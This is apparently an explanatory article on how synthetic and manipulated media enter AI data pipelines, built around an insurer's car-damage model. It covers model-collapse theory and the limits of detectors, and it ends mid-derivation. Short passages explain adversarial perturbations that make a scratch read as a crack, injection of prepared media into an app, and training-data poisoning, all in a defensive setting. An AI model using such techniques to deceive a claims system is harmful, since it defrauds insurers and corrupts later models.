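# Making AI systems robust to synthetic media, and what this requires of data pipelines

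## Where synthetic media enters an AI system

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made wholly or mainly by a generative model. Manipulated media are real recordings or documents that someone has altered so that they misrepresent the original. Both enter AI systems when developers collect them in training data, often unknowingly, and when people submit them to models already in use. A system is robust to such media if it still answers correctly despite them, or at least withholds answers it has no grounds for. Much of this robustness depends on the data pipeline, the steps that collect, filter, label, store and deliver data for training, testing, search or use.

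Motor insurance is a convenient example because the whole chain depends on one kind of picture. *Optimized Car Damage Detection Using CNN and Object Detection Model* (2026) describes accident reporting in which both parties photograph the damage and the insurer estimates the cost from the images. Suppose an insurer builds a model to make these estimates, roughly as published projects have built theirs.

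### An insurer's pipeline, step by step

Synthetic media can first enter an AI system when training images are collected. To build the public dataset *CarDD*, Wang, Li and Wu (2022) crawled Flickr and Shutterstock and ended with 4,000 images of damaged cars. *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* (2018) used 1,790 images from Google, Bing and Baidu, found with search words such as "scratch" and "dent". In 2018 it was fair to assume that a realistic picture of a dented door came from a camera, but today the same search can also return a picture generated for an advertisement. If that picture shows reflections that sheet metal would not produce, a model trained on it learns them as part of what a dent looks like. The 2018 team also built a small set of images whose source it knew, by photographing 92 cars in a public car park four or five times each.

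The next step is curation, the filtering that turns a raw crawl into a training corpus. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates with software and a manual check. They then trained a classifier on 500 hand-picked images to separate damaged cars from everything else, which gave them over 10,000 candidates, and picked the final 4,000 by hand. None of the construction steps they describe checks whether a picture came from a camera. That omission was reasonable at the time, but a good fake would pass every one of these filters. Duplicate-finding software catches copies of a file, so it would miss the same imaginary dent generated in a hundred different pictures. The classifier sorts by content, so it would accept a generated picture of a damaged car.

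Five damage experts from the Chinese insurer Ping An worked with 15 annotators to label the images. Each annotator had first found over 90% of the damage in a set of 100 test images. Labelling took about three minutes per image, and the experts verified every one. They followed the insurer's own claim rules. Where a crack, a dent and a scratch overlap, the label is "crack", because cracks need the most serious repair. Annotators and experts could still agree perfectly on the outline of a dent that never existed, because these checks establish only that the outline fits the picture.

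In training, the developer adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model can use any regularity in the pictures as a cue. If most of the generated images in the corpus show shattered glass, the model may learn to treat the generator's characteristic texture as a sign of shattered glass. It will then do worse on photographs of real windscreens, which lack that texture.

Testing may fail to reveal the problem. Developers usually hold back part of their collection as a test set, and a test set from the same crawl contains the same kinds of fakes. Suppose a tenth of the test images are generated, and the model gets 99% of those right but only 80% of the photographs. The reported accuracy is 81.9%, but the insurer, whose customers mostly send photographs, gets about 80%. The gap grows with the share of fakes in the test set. The answers in a test set can also come from a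 model. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (2026) avoids this by scoring its system against damage outlines that humans verified. Scoring it against model-written descriptions would have measured how closely its output resembled another model's.

The same paper describes the model in use, at what engineers call serving time. A claim passes through seven steps. One model outlines the damage, fixed rules estimate the cost and look up the policy, and a vision-language model (one that takes images and text together) writes the claim letter, damage report, coverage assessment and action plan. A false dent that gets through the first step therefore affects the other six. When the researchers gave the vision-language model only the customer's description, it invented damage to match. Given only the image, it could not reliably find the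 point of impact and had a reported hallucination rate of 78%. So a chatbot-written description can mislead such a system even when every photograph is genuine.

Insurers already receive altered photographs. In *The White Lie Effect*, the British insurer Admiral lists a damaged car that appeared again under a different number plate so that its owner could claim twice, and rear damage added with editing software. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, 71% more than the year before, but the total covers all motor, home and travel fraud, so it doesn't measure the use of generated photographs. The company also credits part of the rise to better detection. In *Yapay zeka ile sigorta dolandırıcılığı*, the Turkish news outlet Habertürk explains that false windscreen damage appeals to fraudsters because insurers pay small claims quickly, from photographs alone. Its figure of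 39 suspect files deserves some caution because it comes from the founder of a company that sells detection software.

Asking for more pictures is of limited help, because agreement between them is weak corroboration. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that current generators can keep an object or a face consistent across many images made from the same reference pictures. A fraudster may also bypass the camera and feed prepared media into the app, which is called an injection attack.

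The last step feeds back into the first, because the insurer stores its claims and uses them to train the next version of the model. A forged photograph that nobody caught is now in the archive as a paid claim, with a label that looks as trustworthy as any other. The archive also holds the model's own outlines, letters and reports. Training each new version on such output can, over several generations, cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or diversity.

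### Hard cases for the definitions

SAS, a software company that sells fraud detection, made two demonstration images that show the difference between synthetic and manipulated media (*Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, 2026). The synthetic image shows a collision on a suburban English street, and a model generated all of it. The manipulated image shows a real yellow car with generated damage to the windscreen, altered number plates and the bystanders removed.

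Most real material is hard to classify as either synthetic or authentic. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark what their systems produce, so regulators have had to define what counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) count content as manipulated when an AI system alters something that already exists, but exempt standard editing and changes that do not alter the substance or meaning.

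A phone may sharpen a photograph and remove noise from it before the owner sees it. The Commission lists both operations among its exempt edits, and the picture is not manipulated in the sense used above, provided that it still shows the car as it was. The list also includes the removal of dust spots left by a dirty lens, but on a car door a dust spot and a stone chip can look much alike. An edit that is harmless in a holiday picture may therefore delete damage the insurer needs to see. For a damage model, the test has to be whether the edit changed the damage shown in the picture, whichever tool made it.

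Text divides in a similar way. A press release from the European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as its example of standard editing, and a driver's account is still the driver's own if a chatbot has only corrected it. The guidelines exclude rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning from standard editing. If the chatbot adds a mention of a cracked bumper that the driver never reported, the statement is manipulated. If the chatbot wrote most of the statement from a few notes, it is synthetic, though it may still be true.

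That last possibility is clearest with pictures. Suppose a driver's only photograph of a crash came out black, and the driver asks a generator to redraw the scene. The crash and the damage are real, but no camera recorded the image. The Commission separates authenticity, whether content is what it purports to be in its source or making, from truthfulness, whether what it represents is correct. The redrawn scene is not authentic, but it may be truthful. Such images are already in circulation. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test collection for image detectors, links 20 AI images to 21 genuine photographs of the same events. An insurer should still not accept a redrawn scene as evidence, because it shows what the driver asked for, and the generator could have produced an equally good picture of a crash that never happened.

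Wu and colleagues recount how Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a video showing an invented bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post carried an accurate label saying that AI had made the video. Like that label, signed metadata and watermarks can help establish how a file was made, but not whether the event it shows took place.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered with small, optimised changes to make a particular model err. The attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, keeps the size of δ below a small limit ε, and searches for a δ that changes the model's output. A person looking at the two images sees the same scratched car door, but the model now classifies the damage as a crack, which costs more to repair. The attack does not require a generative model. An ordinary forgery, by contrast, shows false damage that would also convince a person, and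 one file can combine both techniques.

### Planned, unplanned and hostile data

Developers sometimes add synthetic media to their training data on purpose. An insurer with too few pictures of flat tyres might generate 2,000 of them, label them, and record which tool made them. The pictures may be poor, but the insurer can train the model with and without them, compare the results on real photographs, and delete them if they make the model worse.

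Contamination is the unplanned presence of generated content in data that the developer assumes to be human-made or captured from the world. Poisoning is the deliberate placement of content in training data or a search index to change how a system behaves. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists training-time poisoning separately from inference-time evasion, which deceives a finished model and includes adversarial examples. The same picture of a flat tyre could be planned data, contamination or poison, depending on who put it there and why. The forged photograph in the claims archive harms the next version of the model, but it is contamination because its maker wanted money and was not trying to change the model.

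Contamination follows what people happen to publish, so a developer can estimate how much there is by inspecting a random sample. That sample can easily miss poisoning, because a poisoner chooses what to plant and where, and may plant only a few well-placed items.

### How generated content shifts the data

A model works best when the data it receives resembles the data it learned from. A difference between the two is a distribution shift. Write x for the photograph and y for the correct damage class. The joint distribution of pictures and answers can be factored in two ways:

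P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Any of three distributions can change here. P(x) describes which photographs arrive, P(y) is the share of each damage class, and P(y|x) is how likely each class is to be correct for a given photograph.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. New phones with generative enhancement would have this effect because they make paint look smoother and edges cleaner in photos. A dent should still be labeled a dent, but the model was trained on few such pictures and may label them incorrectly.

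In label shift, the class shares P(y) change while the pictures within each class look the same as before. Developers can cause this themselves. Suppose shattered glass makes up 5% of real claims, and the insurer adds generated examples until it makes up 20% of the training set. The model then overestimates the probability of shattered glass. If it assigns a picture a 50% chance of being shattered glass, the odds are 1. The developer can correct them by multiplying by (0.05/0.20) / (0.95/0.80), about 0.21, which gives a probability of about 17%. This correction is simple if the developer knows both shares. Contamination that nobody has counted distorts the shares in the same way, but the developer lacks the numbers to correct for it.

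Concept shift, a change in P(y|x), is the most troublesome for an insurer. Suppose 1,000 honest customers a month send pictures of shattered windscreens, and 50 fraudsters start sending generated pictures that look the same. The correct answer for such a picture used to be "shattered glass" every time, but now it is "no damage" in 50 cases out of 1,050, or nearly 5%. Better recognition of broken glass does not help, because the generated pictures do show broken glass and the model already recognises it.

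The boundary between these forms depends on whether the generator leaves a trace in its pictures. Even a faint trace makes them, strictly speaking, new inputs, which a model can learn to distinguish from real photographs. Without one, the insurer cannot judge the claim from the photograph alone and needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the repair garage.

### What a developer can do with a suspect item

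The developer can exclude the item, label it, train the model to cope with it, or have the system refuse to decide on it.

A training crawl that loses some genuine photographs to an overly strict synthetic-media filter is usually still good, unless the filter removes most examples of one rare kind of damage. At serving time, the same mistake harms a customer whose car really is damaged. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that an investigator at a British claims firm is concerned this is already happening.

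Labelling keeps the item and attaches a record of its origin, so that the developer can later give the item less weight, keep it out of the test set, or remove it. The record can come from a supplier's declaration, signed metadata, a watermark, or the estimate of a detector (a classifier that infers from the content alone whether a model made or altered it). The record has to survive every crop, resize and file conversion in the pipeline.

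To train the model to cope with generated and altered pictures, the developer shows it examples together with the correct answers. This is probably the natural choice for enhanced phone photographs, since excluding them would soon exclude most customers. It can work for forgeries only while the pictures carry some trace of the forgery, and the developer needs fresh examples whenever new generators appear.

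Refusal passes the claim to a person or to a physical inspection. Wu and colleagues recommend something close to this for consequential decisions: authenticated source records, corroboration through an independent channel, and review in proportion to the stakes. That is a lot to ask for a small windscreen claim, since the insurer pays from photographs to avoid sending anyone to look. The pipeline therefore needs a threshold for referral, staff who can take the referred cases, and a stored record of what they find, which is needed to check whether the threshold is right.

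## Theory of training on generated data

Shumailov and colleagues first formalised model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models are repeatedly trained on data generated by earlier models, in papers from 2023 and 2024. Most of the theory since then concerns models simple enough to solve exactly, mainly normal distributions and linear regression. These models leave out nearly everything that makes modern neural networks work, so their numerical results don't apply to those networks. Researchers can still use them to see which assumption produces which harm.

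### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose repair costs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of £2,000 and a standard deviation of £500. A developer fits a Gaussian to n real costs and discards them. The developer then draws n artificial costs from the fitted curve, fits a new Gaussian to those, and keeps repeating these two steps.

Each fit uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. For a Gaussian these are the sample average m and the average squared distance from it, s²:

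m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Write μ and σ² for the mean and variance of the curve that produced the sample. The average squared distance of the points from μ splits exactly into two parts:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = s² + (m − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of σ². The last term is the squared error of a sample average, and its expected value is σ²/n. That leaves (1 − 1/n)σ² as the expected value of s². The next generation takes s² for the truth and loses the same fraction again, so after t generations

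E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ₀²

With n = 100 and t = 100, 37% of the original variance remains. Meanwhile the mean wanders. Every generation moves it by a random step whose expected square is 1/n of the current variance, and because the steps have no preferred direction, their expected squares add up:

E[(μₜ − μ₀)²] = [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t] σ₀²

After 100 generations this is 63% of the original variance, exactly the amount by which the curve is expected to have narrowed.

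The 37% figure is an average over many repetitions of the whole loop, and it makes collapse look slower than it usually is. A few runs with unusually wide curves pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would stop the average from falling, but the variance would still go to zero with probability one, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. This happens because the changes multiply, so a variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of where it began.

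In their bound, the number of generations before collapse grows in proportion to n, so collapse could take a very long time with large samples. But the Gaussian loop includes only chance in a finite sample, which is one of the three sources of error that *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) adopts from Shumailov and colleagues. The other two are a model family that cannot represent the true distribution and a training procedure that misses the best available fit. People also select what they publish, which can bias the training data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a Gaussian loop in which biased sampling makes the variance collapse rapidly even with 10,000 samples per generation. If a preference for typical outputs removes 10% of the variance in each generation, about 35% is left after ten generations, regardless of n.

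### Why rare cases vanish first

Narrowing a curve affects its tails far more than its middle. Repairs above £2,500, which is one standard deviation above the mean, make up 16% of real repairs. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, their share drops to about 5%. The frequency of repairs above £3,500, which is three standard deviations above the mean, drops from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 2.8 million.

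The same thing happens with categories. Suppose an archive of n claims contains one case of a certain kind of damage, and a model reproduces every kind in its observed proportion. The chance that n new samples contain no such case is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. A kind that disappears cannot return in later generations. A kind with ten cases has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of disappearing in the first generation. Under the formulas that Suresh and colleagues give, a kind with one case has a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with 82% for a kind with ten cases. They find that the time a text model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

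A larger archive therefore does not protect something that still occurs in it only once. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) argues that exact counts over a few generations capture losses that Gaussian approximations miss, and that practical training runs have few generations.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

The loop above discards all earlier data, and its outcome depends heavily on this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a loop that keeps all the data. The comparison uses linear regression, which predicts a number such as the repair cost as a weighted sum of d measurements. Real costs are the sum given by a true set of weights, plus random noise of variance σ². Each generation adds T examples, whose costs come from the previous generation's fitted weights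 plus fresh noise. The test error is the expected squared difference between predictions from the fitted weights and predictions from the true weights.

For the first model, trained on real data alone, this error is

K = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each new batch replaces the last, the error after t generations is K × t, a result that Gerstgrasser and colleagues take from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. Each batch adds its own noise to all the noise that came before. If the developer keeps every batch, the new one makes up only 1/i of the archive at generation i. Its noise moves the fitted weights by 1/i of what it would otherwise have done, and squaring that gives

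error = K × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of K.

| Generation | Old data replaced, same size | Old data replaced, size grows with each generation | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, the developer still discards the old data but draws i times as many synthetic examples in generation i. Each generation's contribution then shrinks as 1/i, and the sum grows without limit, though only logarithmically. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a matching result by Xu and colleagues, that with purely synthetic data and an unbiased estimator, the sample must grow faster than in proportion to the generation number to prevent collapse.

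Keeping old data limits the damage, but in this model there is still no reason to add generated examples. The first generation, trained only on real data, has the lowest error in every column.

### A small share that more data cannot dilute

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study a single round of training in which the dataset grows but a fixed share p of it is synthetic. The synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong set of weights. Write c² for the average squared difference between the answers that the wrong and the true weights give. When the number of examples n is much larger than d, the error is roughly

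error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The fitted weights settle a fraction p of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones, and squaring that distance gives p²c².

If d = 100, σ² = c² = 1 and 10% of the examples are synthetic, both terms equal 0.01 with 10,000 examples. With a million examples, the total is still 0.0101, although the 900,000 real examples alone would give about 0.0001.

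Dohmatob and colleagues write that a 1% share of generated data can be enough for collapse, and a survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), puts the figure at 0.1%. The formula contains no threshold, so any fixed share above zero creates an error floor. At 1%, though, that floor is only a ten-thousandth of c², and the developer in the example would need a million examples before the ordinary sampling error fell to that level. Calling the collapse "strong" is fair in the limit of endless data, but a developer with a small dataset may never notice the effect.

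A 1% synthetic share stops progress here, and extra data also stops helping in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, even though they keep the error under control in an archive that becomes almost entirely synthetic. At generation 100 their archive holds 100T examples and the error is 1.63K, whereas it would be about a hundredth of K if all those examples were real. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulation avoids collapse because they use the word only for error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues count a plateau as collapse.

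The two models also differ in their assumptions about the generator. In the accumulation model, the generator's mistakes come only from having too few real examples, so K shrinks towards zero as the initial batch of real data grows. In the other model, c² stays fixed however much data arrives. This would apply to an insurer that bought photographs whose damage labels all came from the same biased model.

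A developer who knows which examples are synthetic can give them a separate weight in training, but Dohmatob and colleagues find that the best weight goes to zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to deleting them. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, get a better result by putting the synthetic examples first. They study stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters a little after each example. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the synthetic ones keep skewing the parameters until training ends, and the error floor is again of order p² times the squared mismatch. If all the synthetic examples come first, they only determine where training on the real ones starts. The influence of that starting point fades, and the error goes to zero as both sets grow, even at a fixed synthetic share.

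Real datasets are finite, so Li and Zou also derive the exact condition under which the synthetic stage helps. After training on the same real examples, the model must have less error than it would have had from the usual starting point. The starting point matters most in the directions that the real data can hardly correct. If an insurer has few real photographs of flat tyres, for example, accurate generated ones may help a good deal, but later training will do little to correct what the model learns from inaccurate ones.

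In both papers, a mixture can harm larger models more than smaller ones, because larger models can reproduce the mismatch more fully. Dohmatob and colleagues predict that this trend can reverse once the model has more parameters than training examples, though some damage remains.

### Filtering by correctness

Developers rarely train on raw generated data. They usually discard whatever a person, a rule or another model rejects, and such a check can bring in information that the generator lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, add an imperfect verifier to the regression loop. The verifier has its own estimate θ_c of the true weights θ*, and accepts an example with measurements x and cost y if

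|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets how strict the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias. The developer never sees θ_c, only a yes or no for each example.

Suppose the first model's cost estimates are, by chance, £100 too high. An accurate verifier then rejects more of the generated costs at the top of their range than at the bottom. A model trained on the remaining costs gives lower estimates, closer to the truth. But if the verifier judges costs against a value that is £50 too low, the same process pulls the estimates towards that value.

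Yi and colleagues split the error after one round into the chance variation in the generated sample, the part of the first model's chance error that survives the filter, and the bias that the verifier introduces. Along a single direction, with n₀ real examples and n₁ accepted synthetic ones, and leaving out smaller terms, the comparison is

before: σ²/n₀

after: σ² × (m²/n₀ + m/n₁ + b²)

The number m, which is below 1, measures how much the filter reduces the variance, and b comes from the verifier's bias. With σ² = 1, n₀ = 100, n₁ = 800 and m = 0.5, an unbiased verifier cuts the error from 0.01 to about 0.003. The round no longer reduces the error once b² reaches about 0.007.

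Over many rounds, the verifier's bias comes to dominate. Yi and colleagues prove that the filter shrinks the expected distance between the model and θ_c by a constant factor each round. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to θ_c, whatever the truth is. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the limit. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth, but this takes repeated rounds even if each has unlimited examples. With a mildly biased verifier, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse. A strongly biased verifier leaves the model worse than it began.

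The final squared error therefore equals the verifier's squared bias, so filtering helps in the long run only if that bias term is smaller than the original model's squared error. With 100 real examples, the original model has a squared error of 0.01, and a verifier with a squared bias of 0.005 would give a lasting improvement. With 1,000 real examples, the original model's squared error is 0.001, and the same verifier would eventually increase the error.

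A verifier may also be biased by convention. For example, a filter built on the judgement of the Ping An experts who checked the *CarDD* labels would lead a model to follow their insurer's claim rules. Preferences about quality can have a similar effect. Yi and colleagues describe work by Ferbach and colleagues in which selecting outputs by a reward score raises the average score until only the highest-scoring kinds of output are left.

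Han and colleagues make a stronger claim for filters. They train a neural network to select examples so that each round moves the estimate towards the right value, and they say in their abstract that the estimate converges even at a constant sample size. However, their theorem assumes that the estimation noise shrinks to zero, which they justify by letting the sample size grow, if only slowly. The network also needs examples that someone has already labelled as good, and it moves the estimate towards the one those examples give. The method therefore seems to have the same dependence on the verifier, with the labelled examples taking that role.

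Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is limited by its assumption of one true set of weights. This assumption suits estimating a repair cost, which has something close to a right answer, better than writing a good claim letter. Even so, their training runs on handwritten digits and news summaries show early gains that level off.

### The dispute over the word

The disagreement between the two 2024 papers about what to call a plateau is part of a wider confusion about the term "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. Some authors mean that error on real data rises at all, and others that it rises catastrophically or without limit. Some mean that the output loses variety, drops or merges whole categories, loses its rare cases, or includes things that could not occur in real data. Others mean that additional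 data brings smaller gains than it used to.

Researchers can therefore interpret the same results as collapse or as its absence. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

The Gaussian loop shows that some definitions of collapse are fragile. If collapse means unlimited expected error, whether it happens depends on a detail of the variance estimator. Schaeffer and colleagues divide by n − 1, so the expected squared drift of the mean is tσ₀²/n, which grows without limit. With maximum likelihood, which divides by n, the expected squared drift never exceeds σ₀². The variance goes to zero with both estimators.

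Averages are also a poor guide here. Suresh and colleagues show that in the n − 1 version the mean of each run settles at a finite value, even though the squared drift averaged over all runs grows without bound. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that developers care about the one chain of models they train, and defines collapse accordingly. A procedure collapses if there is a fixed distance δ such that, however large the samples, the probability that the chain ends at least δ from the true parameters approaches one as the chain gets longer. This definition is sensible, but at the end of 2025 *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still found no general definition of collapse in the field.

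The other half of the dispute is about whether the theorems' assumptions are realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody deletes the existing data after training a model. In their view, developers of the largest models train on growing and better-filtered collections of real and synthetic data, so theorems that assume replacement are a bad basis for forecasts. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of variance as inevitable, but only under replacement, so it doesn't contradict them. The large single-round training runs in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) don't contradict them either, since rephrased text did not necessarily harm the model.

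Schaeffer and colleagues argue convincingly against the prediction that web-scale models will become useless, though Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper and is not a neutral judge of it. Their argument about timescales is weaker. For the category model, they calculate that the expected time until only one category is left is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. They conclude that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But this calculation is for total collapse, which happens last, and an item that occurs once can vanish in the first round at any sample size. They themselves expect rare cases to disappear, and say that nobody knows how many or how fast.

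Their conditions also describe the pretraining of very large models on web data. Replacement is more realistic for an insurer that must delete claim files after some years and retrains on the recent ones. Even a developer who keeps everything may have the budget to train on only a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error appears to stabilise in that case, but that no one had proved that it does.

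### What the theorems require of a pipeline

The accumulation result requires the developer to keep the original batch and every later one, and to train on all of them. This is the least demanding condition because the developer does not need to record which examples are synthetic, but the theorem assumes that the first batch is entirely real. A company that starts with a web crawl today cannot be sure of this. Older collections are therefore valuable, as are small ones of known origin, such as the photographs of 92 parked cars from 2018.

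Training on synthetic examples first and real ones last requires the pipeline to tell them apart, and the theory gives some idea of how accurately. If a few synthetic examples get into the final stage, that stage is also a mixture and the floor returns, but its height is proportional to the square of their share. Suppose 10% of a collection is synthetic and a detector removes 80% of that without discarding anything real. The synthetic share falls to about 2.2%, and the floor falls to roughly a twentieth of its previous height. This assumes that the examples the detector misses are no more misleading than those it catches, which is doubtful where someone has planted them on purpose.

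Verification requires a source that is more accurate than the model. The insurer should remove examples with wrong labels, including genuine photographs, and can keep generated pictures whose labels are correct, so it doesn't need to know where an example came from. A second model trained on the same archive would probably share many of the first one's mistakes. The garage's repair record is a better candidate because it comes from someone who has handled the car, but the insurer gets one only for claims that led to a repair.

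## Theory of detection and monitoring

Some of the remedies above, such as training on synthetic examples first, work only if the pipeline can tell generated items from real ones. A detector tries to do this from the content alone. The overlap between human and generated content limits how accurate it can be, and better engineering cannot remove that overlap.

### Limits on judging a single item

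The usual measure of overlap is the total variation distance, or TV. If a human source produces the item x with probability H(x) and a generator produces it with probability M(x), then

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between genuine and generated media is 0 if both sources produce each item with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same item. Suppose that half of all items come from the generator and that a detector knows both distributions exactly. Its best strategy is to choose the source more likely to have produced the item. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that even this ideal detector misclassifies a fraction ½(1 − TV) of items. With a TV of 0.2, its error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

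Real detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the sensitivity and the false positive rate together, and the sensitivity can never exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive from this a limit on the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false positive rate. The AUROC is also the probability that a random generated item scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best conceivable curve starts at a sensitivity of TV when the false positive rate is zero, and climbs in a straight line until the sensitivity reaches 1. The area under it gives

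AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated items is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same TV limits sensitivity to 21%. Catching 90% of generated items at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, so it covers photographs and recordings as well as text. Its upper bound on AUROC is often loose. For example, if the scores of human and generated items follow two bell curves of equal width with a TV of 0.2, the AUROC is only 0.64.

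Nobody knows the TV for current generators. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and they support this with two experiments. In a tiny artificial language, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger models came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they sorted tokens (word pieces) into five groups and compared sequences of groups from web pages with sequences from four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model. The distance again fell as model size increased. But grouping tokens can hide differences and cannot add them, so this experiment gives only a lower limit on TV, and that limit can fall even if TV does not. Developers can also raise TV by adding a watermark, which gives detectors a difference to look for.

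Human sources vary too. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that doesn't know how each student normally writes. For any one student, the false positive rate is at least the detector's sensitivity minus the total variation distance (TV) between that student's writing and the generator's. Suppose 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the generator. A detector with 80% sensitivity then wrongly flags at least 75% of their honest work, which alone is 7.5% of all honest essays. If the university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the sensitivity cannot exceed 6%.

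Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument still matters to an insurer, because short accident descriptions leave little room for personal style. A detector's average false positive rate can look acceptable while most false alarms fall on the same few customers.

### Many items from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one item to judge. A social media account has a history of posts, and if one person or one model wrote them all, weak evidence from each adds up. The total variation distance (TV) between two sets of n independent items approaches 1 exponentially as n grows, unless the two sources are identical. The number of items needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single item,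 so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

In the bell-curve example, adding up the scores of 25 independent items raises the AUROC from 0.64 to about 0.96, but the sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1% is still only about 58%. With 100 items, that sensitivity is above 99%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. A simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. The theory predicts a gain, but this one is surprisingly large. If the detector's scores followed a bell curve, a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

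The two papers do not contradict each other, since the AUROC bound applies to whatever counts as one observation. In practice, combining evidence from several items depends on whether the pipeline can group them by source. A crawler can group pages by website, although a site may mix human and generated pages. An insurer may receive hundreds of photographs from one repair garage, but only a few from a customer who claims once in ten years. Five pictures of the same dent are far from independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that more items are needed when they are dependent. To group items by source, the pipeline has to keep a record of the account, website or device each one came from.

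### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1% of the images an insurer receives are synthetic, and its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. Among 10,000 images, 100 are synthetic and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 genuine images. Only 95 of the 293 flagged images, about 32%, are synthetic.

The share of flagged images that are synthetic depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of synthetic images in the whole stream. Schnell gives a similar example for essays, with a false positive rate of 5%. In that example, 16% of flagged essays come from a model if 1% of all essays do, and 95% if half of all essays do. For nine in ten of the insurer's flagged images to be synthetic, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

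The same detector is excellent for cleaning a training corpus. Removing the images it flags cuts the synthetic share from 1% to 0.05%, leaving 5 synthetic images among 9,707, but also discards 198 genuine images.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. An independent check with the same error rates would raise the share of synthetic images among those flagged twice to about 96%. The share would be much lower with two detectors that both mistake smoothed phone photographs for generated ones. Errors in a garage's repair record are more likely to be independent of the detector's.

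Some detectors report a percentage instead of a flag, which is no safer. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled score or an estimated fraction of sentences. Even a genuine probability depends on the base rate in the data used to calibrate the detector. If half of the calibration items came from a model, the correction for label shift from the first section turns 98% into about 33% for a stream in which 1% of items are synthetic.

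### Estimating the share of synthetic items

A detector too weak to judge individual claims can still measure how much synthetic material a stream contains. Let p be the true share, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Flags come from both kinds of item:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

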